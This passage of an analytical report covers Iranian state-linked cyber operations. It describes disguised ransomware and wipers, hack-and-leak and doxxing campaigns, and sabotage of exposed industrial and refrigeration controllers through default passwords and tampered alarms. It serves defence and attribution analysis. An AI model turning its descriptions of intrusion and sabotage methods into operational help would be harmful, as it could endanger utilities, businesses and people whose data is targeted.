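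The group usually broke in through publicly known flaws in internet-facing systems, including one in Fortinet's VPN that it tried against many Israeli targets. It then installed web shells and used stolen accounts to move between machines. On the machines that interested it most, it also installed IPsec Helper, a backdoor that could steal files.

The first version of the program Apostle, which its developers named "wiper-action", dates from 29 November 2020. They designed it to find files of certain types, overwrite them with random data and delete them, but it could not find any. Its list of target file types left out the leading dot ("doc" instead of ".doc"), while the program read each file's type with the dot, so nothing matched.

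The attackers then switched to DEADWOOD, a wiper reportedly used in Saudi Arabia in 2019. DEADWOOD could change users' passwords and disable the keyboard and mouse. It overwrote files with random data but could leave them in place, so they looked encrypted. Agrius demanded a ransom, although only a backup could have restored the files. Ben Shushan Ehrlich does not name the victim, but the date matches Agrius's extortion of Shirbit, an Israeli insurer, in December 2020 under the name BlackShadow.

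By the end of March 2021 Agrius had corrected the mistake and turned Apostle into working ransomware:

1. The operator starts the program with a public key, probably generated on the operator's own machine. Without a key, the program deletes itself.
2. It stops database services, perhaps so that it can open their files.
3. It writes an encrypted copy of each file, using a key derived from a random password. It attaches the password to the copy, encrypted with the operator's public key.
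4. It overwrites and deletes the original, much as the wiper was supposed to do.

The holder of the private key can recover the password and use it to restore the file. The fourth step comes from the wiper, but it is also useful in ransomware, because a victim who could recover the deleted originals would have no reason to pay.

The ransom note in this version addressed a state-owned infrastructure facility in the United Arab Emirates. Ben Shushan Ehrlich thinks the group still wanted disruption, not money, because of the target it chose and because the program began as a wiper. Agrius could have restored the data with the new version, but it is unclear whether it would have. Later that year the group probably used Apostle against Bar-Ilan University, according to Ben Shushan Ehrlich's *New Version Of Apostle Ransomware Reemerges In Targeted Attack On Higher Education* (2021).

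### Pay2Key and the victims who paid

Pay2Key is harder to classify. Hackers using this name began encrypting Israeli companies' networks on about 1 November 2020. *Pay2Kitten* (2020), a report by the Israeli security company ClearSky, attributes the campaign with medium to high confidence to Fox Kitten, also called Pioneer Kitten, which later worked with ransomware gangs. The Pay2Key hackers and Fox Kitten had used the same manually chosen token in a tunnelling program and the same password, "Kharpedar123!", which combines the Persian words for "donkey" and "father".

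The hackers probably got in through remote desktop connections, according to Check Point Research's *Ransomware Alert* (2020). ClearSky also lists flaws in VPNs and Microsoft's email servers as ways in. The hackers could then spread the ransomware across an entire network within an hour. They routed all traffic to their server through one infected machine, which made the server harder to find. They demanded seven to nine bitcoin, or about $110,000 to $140,000, and in a few cases accepted three.

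The encryption was sound, and the hackers' server supplied the public key, so the hackers should have been able to decrypt the files. But ClearSky found that they sometimes withheld the keys after victims paid, and that in several cases the program crashed or failed to decrypt the files. ClearSky did not publish how many paying victims recovered their data.

In December the hackers broke into Amital, an Israeli software company, and through it reached more than 40 other firms, by ClearSky's count. Globes' *Iranian hackers aim to sow panic in Israel* reports that the attack on Amital's own servers was thwarted but that it hit dozens of customers. It is therefore unclear how many of these firms lost data.

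The next victim was Habana Labs, an AI chip company that Intel had bought a year earlier for $2 billion. ClearSky believes the hackers entered through a Fortinet VPN server that had a known flaw and whose passwords had already leaked to a criminal forum. They stole source code and business documents and threatened to publish them, according to a Check Point Research news bulletin. Globes reported that the hackers said the material concerned Habana's Goya chip.

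The FBI concluded in 2024 that Pay2Key was an information operation meant to undermine Israel's cyber security rather than to collect ransoms. ClearSky also thought the ransom was probably "just a bonus" for a group that mainly spied. It suspected that the hackers encrypted only less important victims so that their spying on the main targets would stay secret.

The hackers may still have made a real profit, however. At least four victims had paid by mid-November, according to Check Point Research's *Pay2Key* (2020). Four payments would have brought in roughly $190,000 if every victim had bargained the price down to three bitcoin, or roughly $560,000 at the highest price. Check Point Research and the blockchain company Whitestream traced the money to what appeared to be Excoino, an Iranian exchange where the bitcoin could be sold and which requires its customers to have an Iranian identity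 number. The records do not show whether the person who moved the money there was a hacker earning private income or was collecting it for an agency. Hackers with orders to frighten Israeli companies could also have kept the ransoms.

### Encryption without a ransom demand

Moses Staff, which appeared in September 2021, did not ask for money. The group said it wanted to expose Israeli "crimes" and published stolen data. Check Point Research drew no firm conclusion about who was behind it, but Sophos has moderate confidence that it works for Iran while posing as an activist group.

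The hackers presumably entered through known flaws in public-facing servers such as Microsoft Exchange. They listed the network's machines and collected administrator passwords, then built a separate version of their malware for each victim. The malware copied itself from machine to machine and, at a set time, encrypted entire disks with DiskCryptor, a freely available program. It also installed a start-up screen that required a password the hackers did not intend to provide.

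Their victims still had a chance of recovery. The malware usually calculated each computer's password from the computer's name and some fixed text, so an investigator with a copy of the malware could repeat the calculation. The malware also passed the password between its components in a command, so security software that logged commands might have recorded it. Check Point Research explained both methods but did not report how many victims used them.

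### DarkBit and the Technion

In February 2023 a group calling itself DarkBit attacked the Technion, an Israeli science and engineering university. Two months later Microsoft (2023) described a destructive attack by hackers who used the DarkBit name and posed as extortionists. Microsoft did not name the victim, but Wiz (2023), a cloud security company, identifies these hackers as the group that attacked the Technion. The details below therefore probably describe that attack.

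Microsoft attributes the operation to two teams. MuddyWater probably broke in through unpatched software and handed access to a team that Microsoft now calls Storm-1084. Storm-1084 then explored the network, sometimes waiting weeks or months between steps. It may be a part of MuddyWater that carries out destructive attacks, or a separate team that also works with others.

Two weeks before the encryption, the hackers reached the computer that synchronised the organisation's user accounts with Microsoft's cloud. They extracted the password of the synchronising account, which had full administrator rights left over from an older system and did not need a second factor. They also used another administrator's account through an open remote desktop session, which avoided its two-factor check.

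On the day of the attack, the hackers used the network's management system to switch off security tools and start the ransomware on many machines, where it left ransom notes. In the cloud, they deleted server farms, virtual machines, storage accounts and virtual networks within a few hours. They also ran thousands of searches in the organisation's mailboxes, apparently to find or copy sensitive messages, and sent emails in the name of a senior employee.

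A decryption key cannot restore a deleted cloud server. Microsoft treated these irreversible deletions as evidence that the hackers' real aim was destruction.

The best documented recovery from DarkBit's encryption is by the Israeli security company Profero. Paganini (2025) reports in *Researchers cracked the encryption used by DarkBit ransomware* that in 2023 Profero helped an unnamed client whose servers each held many virtual machines. The attackers did not negotiate. Profero found that the program generated keys with too little randomness, and that knowing the time of encryption ruled out enough of them for a computer to try the rest. Profero then noticed that the program had left most of each large virtual disk unencrypted, so it could copy most of the files it needed "without decryption", SC Media reports.

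### Agrius drops the ransom note

From January to October 2023, Agrius attacked Israeli universities and technology companies, according to Unit 42's *Agonizing Serpens (Aka Agrius) Targeting the Israeli Higher Education and Tech Sectors*. The group sought intellectual property and personal data but did not ask for a ransom in these attacks.

In the October attack that Unit 42 describes, the hackers entered through vulnerable web servers. They used a custom program to extract identity numbers, passport scans, email addresses and home addresses from databases, and tried to send the results to their own servers. They then tried three new wipers:

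| Wiper | What it was built to do |
|---|---|
| MultiLayer | Overwrite and delete files, remove Windows' built-in recovery copies and erase the part of the disk needed to start the computer |
| PartialWasher | Let an operator choose which files, folders or drives to damage |
| BFG Agonizer | Evade security software, damage the start of the disk and crash the computer |

Unit 42 reports that its own company's security product blocked the wipers, so the case provides little evidence of how they would perform on less protected networks.

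PartialWasher and BFG Agonizer have creation dates of 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel. The wider campaign had begun nine months earlier, so the dates suggest that Agrius hurried to use access it already had or was seeking. But such dates are easy to forge, and MultiLayer's creation date is in 2093.

Agrius still used ransomware that same year, attacking Israeli organisations with a new program called Moneybird. Not every wiper aimed at Israel after October 2023 came from Iran. Check Point Research's *Hamas-affiliated Threat Actor WIRTE Continues its Middle East Operations* (2024) links one of them, SameCoin, to a group associated with Hamas.

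### Real criminal services in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, attackers used Qilin, an established criminal ransomware service, against an Israeli government hospital. According to the security company Vali Cyber, Check Point believes the attackers had links to MuddyWater. The use of a criminal service changes the problem for investigators, because its operators may hold working decryption keys and be willing to negotiate even if the person who chose the victim only wants disruption.

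*Links between Iranian APTs and conventional cybercrime are becoming increasingly visible* (2026), a summary of Check Point's research by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, reports that groups tied to MOIS once only imitated criminals, but some now buy criminals' tools and join their affiliate programmes. The team behind Handala, for example, used Rhadamanthys, a password-stealing program sold on the black market. KELA's *Beyond the Regime* links the latest resurgence of Pay2Key, now a ransomware service, to the current war.

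### What the disguise gains, and how it fails

Ben Shushan Ehrlich argues that ransomware lets a state send a message without taking direct blame. Russia's NotPetya malware did this in Ukraine in 2017, destroying data behind a false ransom demand. The disguise can also delay recovery, because managers who believe the ransom note may spend the first days bargaining instead of restoring backups and checking whether the intruders are still inside. A public demand with a deadline also spreads fear among other companies, which ClearSky thought was one of Pay2Key's aims.

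Specialists have not been fooled for long. Microsoft connected DarkBit to MuddyWater within about two months, partly because the hackers had sent threatening emails from an internet address already linked to that group. They also controlled their malware through a web domain that Microsoft was highly confident belonged to MuddyWater. Agrius gave itself away through the name "wiper-action" and code that Apostle shared with Agrius's spying tool. Ben Shushan Ehrlich calls such clear evidence rare, because investigators usually have to guess attackers' intentions.

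What the attackers' program did to the disk matters more to a victim than what the attackers intended. Moses Staff never offered to restore anything, but its encryption was reversible in some circumstances. Some companies paid Pay2Key and did not get their files back. Before paying, a victim can ask the attackers to decrypt a few sample files, though a successful test does not guarantee that they will restore the rest. Victims should also keep copies of the damaged disks and security logs, because specialists may later find a way to recover the data, as Profero did.

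## Stealing and leaking data to influence the public

When Agrius demanded a ransom from the Israeli insurer Shirbit in 2020, it also opened a public Telegram channel to display the stolen data. *Influence Operations Disguised as Cyber Operations*, from the Israeli think tank JISS, explains that the channel helped the hackers look independent of Tehran. Specialists call this kind of attack a hack-and-leak operation, which aims to harm the data's owner or influence people who hear about the theft.

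### From a stolen file to a public threat

Iranian operations of this kind tend to follow a similar sequence, though the hackers may skip some steps or change their order:

1. The hackers copy emails, customer records or staff files. The data need not be secret if its publication would embarrass or frighten someone.
2. They select the most damaging items. They may also remove the context, pass off old data as new or add something false, since a few genuine files make the rest easier to believe.
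3. They take the credit through an activist persona, often one named after a popular cause.
4. They publish on a website and on Telegram, often a little at a time so that each release makes news.
5. They offer material to journalists, whose reports reach far more people and carry more weight than an anonymous website.
6. They threaten people whose names appear in the files.
7. They claim to have taken or controlled more than they did.

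### The 2020 emails to American voters

Two weeks before the 2020 American presidential election, Democratic voters received emails that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group that supported Donald Trump. The senders claimed to have broken into the entire voting system and threatened to come after anyone who did not vote for Trump.

A year later, the Justice Department's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged for Cyber-Enabled Disinformation and Threat Campaign* announced the indictment of two men who worked for an Iranian contractor. Prosecutors allege that the hackers tried to break into voter websites in about 11 states and downloaded data on more than 100,000 voters from one site. The hackers also allegedly sent threats to tens of thousands of people and circulated a video that purported to show someone using voter data to create fraudulent ballots.

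The hackers had stolen voter records, but nothing in the charges suggests that they could change a vote. Many states sell or publish voters' names, addresses and party registrations, so an email that quoted these details was little evidence that its sender had access to the voting system. The threat was frightening whether or not the hackers had that access.

American officials publicly blamed Iran for the emails on 21 October, about a day after most of them went out. Nobody has shown that the emails changed how people voted. The US Intelligence Community's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 U.S. Federal Elections* (2021) expressly left out any assessment of whether foreign interference affected the result.

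### Albania's government files

Albania hosts the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian group that has called for overthrowing Iran's government. The Justice Department thinks this is why hackers from Iran's intelligence ministry (MOIS) leaked Albanian government documents in 2022 under the name Homeland Justice.

According to a joint advisory by the FBI and CISA, the hackers entered the government's network about 14 months before they destroyed anything, and copied email for much of that time. In June 2022 they set up the Homeland Justice website and began posting messages against the MEK. In July they encrypted files and left a political message on officials' screens. When the network's defenders responded, the hackers released a wiper.

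Homeland Justice advertised batches of stolen documents and published them as archives or screen recordings. It also ran online polls on which batch to release next, giving followers a reason to return.

Albania had to take down many online public services, but Microsoft, which helped investigate, found that the attempted destruction affected less than 10 per cent of the government's systems. On 7 September Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over the attack and gave the embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. About two days later, Homeland Justice claimed another theft of government documents.

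If Iran wanted Albania to expel the MEK, the operation failed. Iran also lost its embassy in Tirana because of it. The operation may have succeeded as a punishment or as a warning to other countries that shelter Iranian dissidents, but no public evidence shows that another government changed its policy as a result.

### The Trump campaign files that newspapers left unpublished

In June 2024 hackers working for the Revolutionary Guards sent a phishing email to a senior official of an American presidential campaign. Microsoft reported that they sent it from the hacked account of a former adviser. From 22 July someone using the name "Robert" and an AOL address sent Politico internal documents from Donald Trump's campaign, including a 271-page file it had compiled on the weaknesses of JD Vance, who became Trump's running mate. The New York Times and the Washington Post also received material.

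All three outlets reported the theft but did not publish the file. They judged that the hack was a bigger story than the documents, which drew heavily on Vance's public statements. In 2016, by contrast, American newspapers wrote many articles based on Democratic Party emails that Russian intelligence had stolen.

The hackers also sent excerpts to people associated with Joe Biden's campaign. American agencies said they had no information that any recipients replied. In late September the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Vance file, arguing that voters should be able to read it. The social network X suspended his account and blocked links to the file. The next day the Justice Department charged three Iranians over the hack.

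Trump won the election, and there is no sign that the leak did much harm to his campaign. It is unclear how much the editors' decision not to publish the file mattered, because it might have made little difference even on the front page. The hackers can still use unpublished data. After the June 2025 war, "Robert" told Reuters that the group held about 100 gigabytes of emails from Trump's associates and might sell them.

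### Handala and its related brands

Handala appeared in December 2023, two months after the Gaza war began, and at first presented itself as a pro-Palestinian group. It took its name from a cartoon character who symbolises the Palestinian cause. JISS argues that since the summer of 2025 Iran has cared less about hiding its role and more about publicity.

Iranian media help provide that publicity. In March 2026 Handala claimed to have identified the person who runs Vahid Online, a popular Persian-language news channel, and Iranians who had sent it material. The state-affiliated news agency Tasnim then reported that Iran had used Handala's information to aim missiles and arrest contributors. JISS treats the report as a public admission that Handala serves the state. Tasnim may have exaggerated, but its report could scare people out of sending videos to the channel even if nobody was arrested.

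The Justice Department seized four domains on 19 March 2026. Handala had used one to announce hacks and another, "RedWanted", to publish lists of people. The other two belonged to Homeland Justice and Karma. Investigators also traced death threats to a Handala email account. The sites shared leak pages and Iranian internet addresses, which is good evidence of a common operation. But SentinelOne points out that each name may serve a different audience or purpose.

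In June a Telegram channel affiliated with the Guards identified Yahya Hosseini Panjaki as Handala's commander, according to Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026). This Iranian source supports the American account, though it is not an official government channel.

The seizure barely interrupted Handala. Iran's Fars news agency announced a new Handala website the next day, and Homeland Justice also set up new sites and channels. JISS therefore considers the seizure more valuable as a formal accusation than as a way of stopping the leaks.

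Shutting down leak sites permanently would not recover the stolen data. DomainTools Investigations' *MrHex* (2026) describes a newer brand of that name that turned stolen files into searchable databases, including 8,059 supposed US Army records and 38,765 supposed Israeli police records. Some of the files, such as emails belonging to the FBI director, Kash Patel, had already appeared in earlier leaks. One of the people behind MrHex said that Handala had supplied material for redistribution. MrHex's sites were offline by 20 October, for unknown reasons.

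### Handala's claims and what others found

Handala often has some real access, which makes its larger claims more believable. Hackread's *Handala Hacking Group Claims Breach of California Water Service* gives an example from June 2026 involving Israeli military radar. The table compares this and other claims with what outsiders could establish.

| Date in 2026 | Handala's claim | What others found |
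|---|---|---|
| March | Full details of 50 Israeli pilots who had bombed Iran | Old data from a job-search website, about people who were not necessarily pilots |
| March | Access to the Israeli army's Persian-language accounts | Israeli media reported a breach of two devices about six months earlier |
| June | Shutdown of Israeli military radar networks | Access to a town hall's telephone system |
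| June | Ability to cut off water in Californian cities | Billing records and a GPS-correction system; no confirmed access to water controls |
| November | Bomb threats to "prisons across the United States" | Officials confirmed threats on inmates' tablets at three local jails |

Handala presented the California Water Service hack as retaliation for American strikes that may have damaged two water storage facilities in southern Iran. It said it had spared the water supply as a warning. In *Cyber Intel Brief*, Miller-Osborn, Miller and Slowik (2026) found that the five gigabytes Handala published on 11 June contained customers' names, addresses and payment histories, and administrator passwords for a system that gives repair crews more accurate GPS positions.

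The company's account differs. SJV Water's *Iranian-linked hacking group did not breach CalWater billing system, company says* reports that a spokeswoman described the billing system as secure. In her written statement, she said only that there was no known operational disruption to water, wastewater or billing. A billing system can keep running while someone copies its data, so her statement does not refute the analysis. The published records are evidence that customers' data leaked, though they do not show exactly where the hackers obtained it.

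No one has reported that the hack affected the water supply. California Water Service Group, the utility's parent company, told investors in that quarter's report that its risk factors had not materially changed. Handala's claim still required the company to reassure customers while it investigated, largely because the hackers said they had spared the water supply. They could have said this without having access to any pumps.

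Handala gained real access in the jail hack but also made an inflated claim. It emailed Reuters on 16 November and supplied about 130 gigabytes of data, including nearly 1,000 transcripts of inmates' text conversations and nearly 1,300 recordings, apparently of personal calls. Reuters reviewed the data and interviewed jail officials for its 4 December story, which The Jerusalem Post published as *Handala hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats across multiple states*. Officials in Texas, Iowa and Oklahoma confirmed the threat's wording.

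Handala said it had reached the jails through three suppliers and named Prodigy Solutions and Tech Friends. Prodigy would neither confirm nor deny a breach, but officials in two states said the company had told them of an incident. Tech Friends said the hackers had not targeted it. The number of jails affected is unknown, but the harm to privacy extends to relatives and friends who called an inmate.

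### When hackers publish employees' addresses

Doxxing means publishing someone's personal details, such as a home address or phone number, to expose them to harassment or violence. A stolen staff directory may contain only names and job titles, but a hacker can match these with social media profiles and older leaks to find employees' home addresses, which are harder to change than a password.

By 9 March 2026 Handala had posted personal details of about 190 people whom it connected with Israel's army or government. It told them that it knew where they lived and that consequences would follow. On about 1 March, someone using its email account told two critics of Iran that a Mexican drug cartel had their home addresses, and offered $250,000 for their murder. The recipients had no way to know whether the threat was real. The Justice Department published no evidence that the cartel had agreed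 to this, and did not report that anyone had acted on the threat.

A company would normally find out what the hackers took before telling staff or the public, but Handala may publish names before the company has finished investigating. SentinelOne therefore argues that the technical investigation, legal review, public statements and protection of staff have to happen at the same time.

A company can warn everyone whose data the hackers might hold before it knows exactly whose data they took. Employees need someone to call at any hour, and those who receive threats may need help from the police or a temporary place to stay. They should keep threatening messages as evidence and not reply. Relatives need a warning too, since the hackers may contact them.

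Early public statements are risky. Stryker, for example, had to correct its first one about malware. If a company denies a theft and the hackers then publish the files, customers may also doubt its accurate statements about safety. It is safer to say which services are working, what is still unknown and when the next update will come, without repeating the hackers' figures.

### Do the media and security companies do the hackers' work?

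Handala's claims would reach fewer people if journalists and security companies ignored them. Sean Malone of the security company BeyondTrust called the group's boast about sparing California's water "the psychological operation itself" (Alger, 2026, *Security Experts Discuss Validity of Handala's Cal Water Hacking Claim*). On this view, anyone who repeats the boast helps carry out the operation.

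The coverage of that hack supports the argument. Miller-Osborn and colleagues suggested that the hackers probably reached the billing data through the GPS system, but published no technical evidence of this. A day later, executives of two other security companies treated it as established and drew lessons from it. One of them, John Gallagher of Viakoo, called the hack a "highly dangerous" warning shot, though he accepted that nobody had confirmed any disruption of water controls. All four experts in Alger's article worked for companies that sell security products.

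But the utility's customers needed to know whether their water was safe, and silence would not have helped them. SJV Water got useful answers to its questions, and security analysts supplied the best evidence against Handala's claim. Journalists can report a claim without adopting it, for example by keeping unverified figures out of headlines and not linking to stolen personal data. Editors can also report a theft without publishing the stolen material, as some did with the 2024 campaign leak.

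Leaks also appear to be an inefficient way for Iran to reach a mass audience. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) cites a count of nearly one billion views in 50 days for posts by Iranian diplomatic accounts, which included AI-made memes mocking American leaders and required no hacking. Views do not measure persuasion, and no comparable count exists for Handala's leaks. Stolen data also lets hackers frighten particular people, for example by emailing them death threats, which can work without press coverage.

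## Attacks on industrial control systems

CyberAv3ngers, the Revolutionary Guards team also known as the Shahid Kaveh Group, has changed the programs that run industrial machinery. Handala took files from the California Water Service, but those files did not show that Handala could control a pump.

### A controller, its program and the operator's screen

A programmable logic controller (PLC) at a town's water tank reads the water level from a sensor and switches the pump on or off according to its program. Engineers write the program in the manufacturer's software on an ordinary computer, then load it into the controller. The program and its settings form the project file.

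The operator's screen shows only the numbers the controller sends. The alarm for an overfull tank is often part of the controller's program, so an intruder who can rewrite that program may be able to keep the pump running and silence the alarm.

Many controllers were easy to reach because their designers assumed that anyone who could connect was already inside the plant. Owners later put them on the internet, often through a mobile-network modem, so that a contractor could check a remote pumping station without driving to it. Search engines such as Shodan list this equipment. If a controller has no password, or still has its factory password, a stranger can connect to it using the same software the plant's engineer uses. In April 2026, Unit 42's *Threat Brief* counted roughly 5,600 internet addresses worldwide with exposed equipment from one American maker, Rockwell Automation.

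Breaking into an industrial control system is easier than using it to cause a specific effect. An intruder may not know what a valve does if it is labelled only with a number. The system's project file can help, because it records how the equipment is connected and what limits the engineers set.

### At least 75 Unitronics controllers

CyberAv3ngers began breaking into American water facilities on 22 November 2023. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated 2024) counts at least 75 compromised devices in about four waves up to January 2024, including at least 34 belonging to American water and wastewater facilities. All the devices were made by the Israeli company Unitronics and had a default password or none. The hackers put a message on the devices' screens saying all equipment made in Israel was a "legal target".

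The updated advisory shows that the hackers erased each controller's original program and loaded one with no inputs or outputs, so the controller could neither read its sensors nor operate anything. They also changed settings to stop the owners from repairing the device remotely. News reports usually describe these attacks only as defacements.

The best-known victim was the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* cites reports that the hackers shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line there on 25 November. The security company Securonix thinks the campaign was meant to show that the hackers had access, not to cause physical harm. This fits their apparent practice of attacking whatever Unitronics devices they could find.

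The group's claims about its attacks are unreliable. CISA found that several of the attacks the group had claimed in Israel since 2020 never happened.

### IOCONTROL

In December 2024 the industrial security company Claroty described IOCONTROL, custom malware that it linked to CyberAv3ngers. IOCONTROL runs on Linux, the operating system in many routers, cameras and industrial devices. Claroty's sample came from a fuel-station control system. Such malware lets hackers keep access to a device and send it commands, whereas the Unitronics attacks relied on weak passwords and the devices' own functions.

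IOCONTROL shows that the group, or someone working for it, could develop tools for specialised equipment. The malware's role in the 2026 attacks is doubtful. Securonix presents those attacks as part of an ongoing IOCONTROL campaign, but the American government's account does not mention it.

### The 2026 attacks on American controllers

Advisory AA26-097A, which the FBI and six other agencies published on 7 April 2026 and updated on 22 July, describes attacks since at least March on local government, water and energy organisations. The April version focused on Rockwell's controllers. The update added the European makers Schneider Electric and Siemens, and warned that others might be affected.

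The hackers connected to the controllers from rented servers abroad, using the manufacturers' programming software. They copied project files, then altered or deleted parts of the programs and falsified the values on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a machine could enter an unsafe state without anyone knowing.

The hackers' method had changed considerably since 2023. In one American case, they loaded a program that still did the controller's normal work but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. An operator would quickly notice a dead controller but might miss this sabotage because the controller seemed to be working. Stuxnet also hid its sabotage from operators.

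The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss only "in a few cases", and do not publish the number of victims or describe any injury or wrecked equipment. Disabling a safety shutdown can lead to an accident only if something else also goes wrong. It is more serious than defacing a screen because the operator loses protection against both ordinary faults and further tampering.

### Eighteen months of preparation

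The agencies do not name CyberAv3ngers as the attacker. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (30 November 2026) directly attributes the newer campaign to the group. That campaign targeted American water and wastewater facilities and Britain's energy sector.

Unit 42 found more than 65 servers that the group had rented from six European companies, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). Many had copies of the same Windows system with legitimate engineering software installed. One server in Switzerland gained tools for another type of industrial equipment each month from March to June 2026. Its address is also on the FBI's list of those used in the American attacks, which is good evidence that Unit 42 and the FBI are describing the same hackers. The match is weaker evidence of who the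 hackers are, because Unit 42 may have started from the FBI's list.

The preparation began well before the war. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) reports that Unit 42 tracked the hackers' shift from one manufacturer's equipment to several between February 2025 and August 2026. French investigators found that the group had programs for controlling Schneider, Siemens and Rockwell equipment by June 2024 at the latest. The FBI thinks the attacks escalated in response to the war. This is compatible with the earlier preparation, since the hackers could have prepared the tools first and used them more aggressively once the fighting began.

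The hackers did not need custom malware, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), and their connections could look like an engineer's normal work. But much of Unit 42's evidence comes from the hackers' servers, and it shows more about how they prepared than about what they achieved. Wes (2026), in *[SIGNALS WEEKLY] CyberAv3ngers*, points out that the findings do not establish that every target was compromised or that physical damage occurred.

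A British case from July 2026 is harder to assess. A small power plant went offline for four days, and The Telegraph's unnamed sources blamed Iranian hackers. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, reports that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name the plant. The outage had no noticeable effect on the national supply. Unit 42's finding that CyberAv3ngers targeted British energy makes an Iranian attack more plausible, but no published evidence connects the group to this plant.

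### Supermarket refrigerators in France

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites. Most were supermarkets, including branches of Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché. The others included small butcher's shops, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The best account of the damage is the French government report *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (CERT-FR, 2026).

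Frost builds up on a commercial freezer's cooling coils, so its controller regularly runs a short defrost cycle. The hackers set the defrost temperatures high. Food spoiled, and fires broke out in at least 15 cases. CERT-FR does not explain how the fires started, but heaters that ran too long are a likely cause. Some shops had to throw away all their perishable food, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026).

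The hackers also changed the alarm thresholds so that maintenance staff would not notice the warming for hours. This detail comes from research by the French security company Sekoia, summarised in IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026). Retail managers thought the attack might cost tens of millions of euros, but no audited total is public.

Most of the affected stores used controllers from the Danish company Danfoss. These manage a shop's refrigeration from one place, and their web pages let staff adjust temperatures and review alarms remotely (Doriane, 2026, *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure*). On 11 October, Sekoia counted more than 2,700 Danfoss systems exposed to the internet, about 1,700 of them in France. Most ran outdated software with publicly known flaws. At least two affected shops used Dixell equipment instead (Poireault, 2026, *French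 Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*), so replacing one brand would not have solved the problem. Thousands of refrigeration devices were still exposed on 15 October (Jones, 2026, *Thousands of refrigerator devices remain exposed following French cyberattack*).

France blamed the Shahid Kaveh Group on 9 November. CERT-FR gives four reasons:

- The servers used in the attack had also searched for Schneider equipment in a way that investigators associate with the group.
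- The attackers used FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan that the group habitually uses.
- CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet tied to the group, publicised the attack on 13 October.
- The attackers' servers contained traces of Persian.

The last three pieces of evidence are weak on their own. Anyone can use FOFA, a propaganda outlet can publicise someone else's attack, and a hacker can plant words in another language. The shared servers are better evidence, and the group had already claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment that spring. France's intelligence services took part in the investigation and may have evidence that they did not publish. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) notes that NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacking group, has made rival claims. Iran called the French accusation "baseless and biased". The public evidence makes Shahid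 Kaveh the most likely attacker but does not prove that it was responsible.

ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026) says French officials blamed two of the Guards' units for the refrigeration attacks. CERT-FR attributes the attacks to Shahid Kaveh alone and blames the other unit, Shahid Shoostari, for earlier operations, such as the 2023 hack of the satirical newspaper Charlie Hebdo.

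A second wave on the night of 1 November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries and three sites of the French blood service, where staff had to move some of the blood to other cold stores. The method looks similar, but Martin (2026) notes in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that the French report does not address this wave. Someone else could have copied the first attack, which had been in the news for weeks by then.

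### A ladder of evidence

KELA (2026) tracks pro-Russian and Iranian-linked groups that target water and energy systems, and found that some of the effects they claimed were not supported when checked. Four of SentinelOne's six questions are enough to grade most cases: whether the intruder saw a control screen, changed a setting or program, altered the physical process, or physically harmed people, goods or equipment.

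| Case | Highest step supported by public evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| California Water Service, June 2026 | None; the hackers had billing data and access to a GPS system | Whether they ever saw a control screen |
| Unitronics devices, 2023–24 | Altered process: a pump reportedly stopped at Aliquippa; programs replaced elsewhere | How many other sites lost a working process |
| IOCONTROL | Access to devices | Whether it changed any process |
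| American controllers, 2026 | Altered process, in "a few cases" | Number of victims and size of losses |
| British power plant, July 2026 | Altered process, if the press account of the outage is right | Cause of the outage and Iran's role |
| Small French hydroelectric plants, October 2026 | Changed settings, probably; France reports "moderate" effects | What the effects were |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | Physical harm: spoiled food and at least 15 fires | Total cost |
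| European refrigeration, November 2026 | Physical harm: spoiled food | Who did it |

The ladder measures what happened, not who was responsible or how skilled they were. The French attack reached the highest step, even though the equipment was poorly protected, because a few hours at the wrong temperature are enough to ruin a freezer's contents. The hackers who rewrote safety instructions in the United States probably had to understand more about the process, but they caused less known harm.

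### Sites that depend on cooling and power

Data centres, hospitals and laboratories also need controlled cooling and a steady power supply. None of the cases in the table involved a data centre, so any conclusions about data centres are inferences.

The risk probably depends more on whether anyone can reach a site's building equipment from outside than on how well the site protects its main computer network. A contractor may have installed a modem on a chiller years ago without telling the security staff. The FBI advises owners to ask their service providers about such connections, because some providers monitor equipment over the internet and may not know about the attacks.

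Backup units may not help if they share a weakness with the main units. In France, one type of controller failed in hundreds of shops on the same night. If a site's main and spare chillers use the same exposed controller model, an intruder could plausibly stop both.

A crowded computer hall can also overheat much faster than a freezer thaws, which leaves staff less time to intervene. Unlike blood or laboratory samples, modern servers usually have built-in protection that slows them down or switches them off when they get too hot, so an outage is more likely than widespread destruction of hardware.

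Because hackers tampered with alarms in both the American and French attacks, a site needs at least one temperature alarm that does not pass through the cooling controller. A mechanical cut-off that no network command can change would protect against overheating even if the controller's program were malicious.

Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to the program. The FBI recommends using it, but only after engineers have checked the program, because the switch would also lock in any malicious changes. Disconnecting a controller from the internet after a break-in also leaves any malicious changes in place. Engineers have to compare its program with a trusted copy stored offline, and make sure that the copy dates from before the intrusion.

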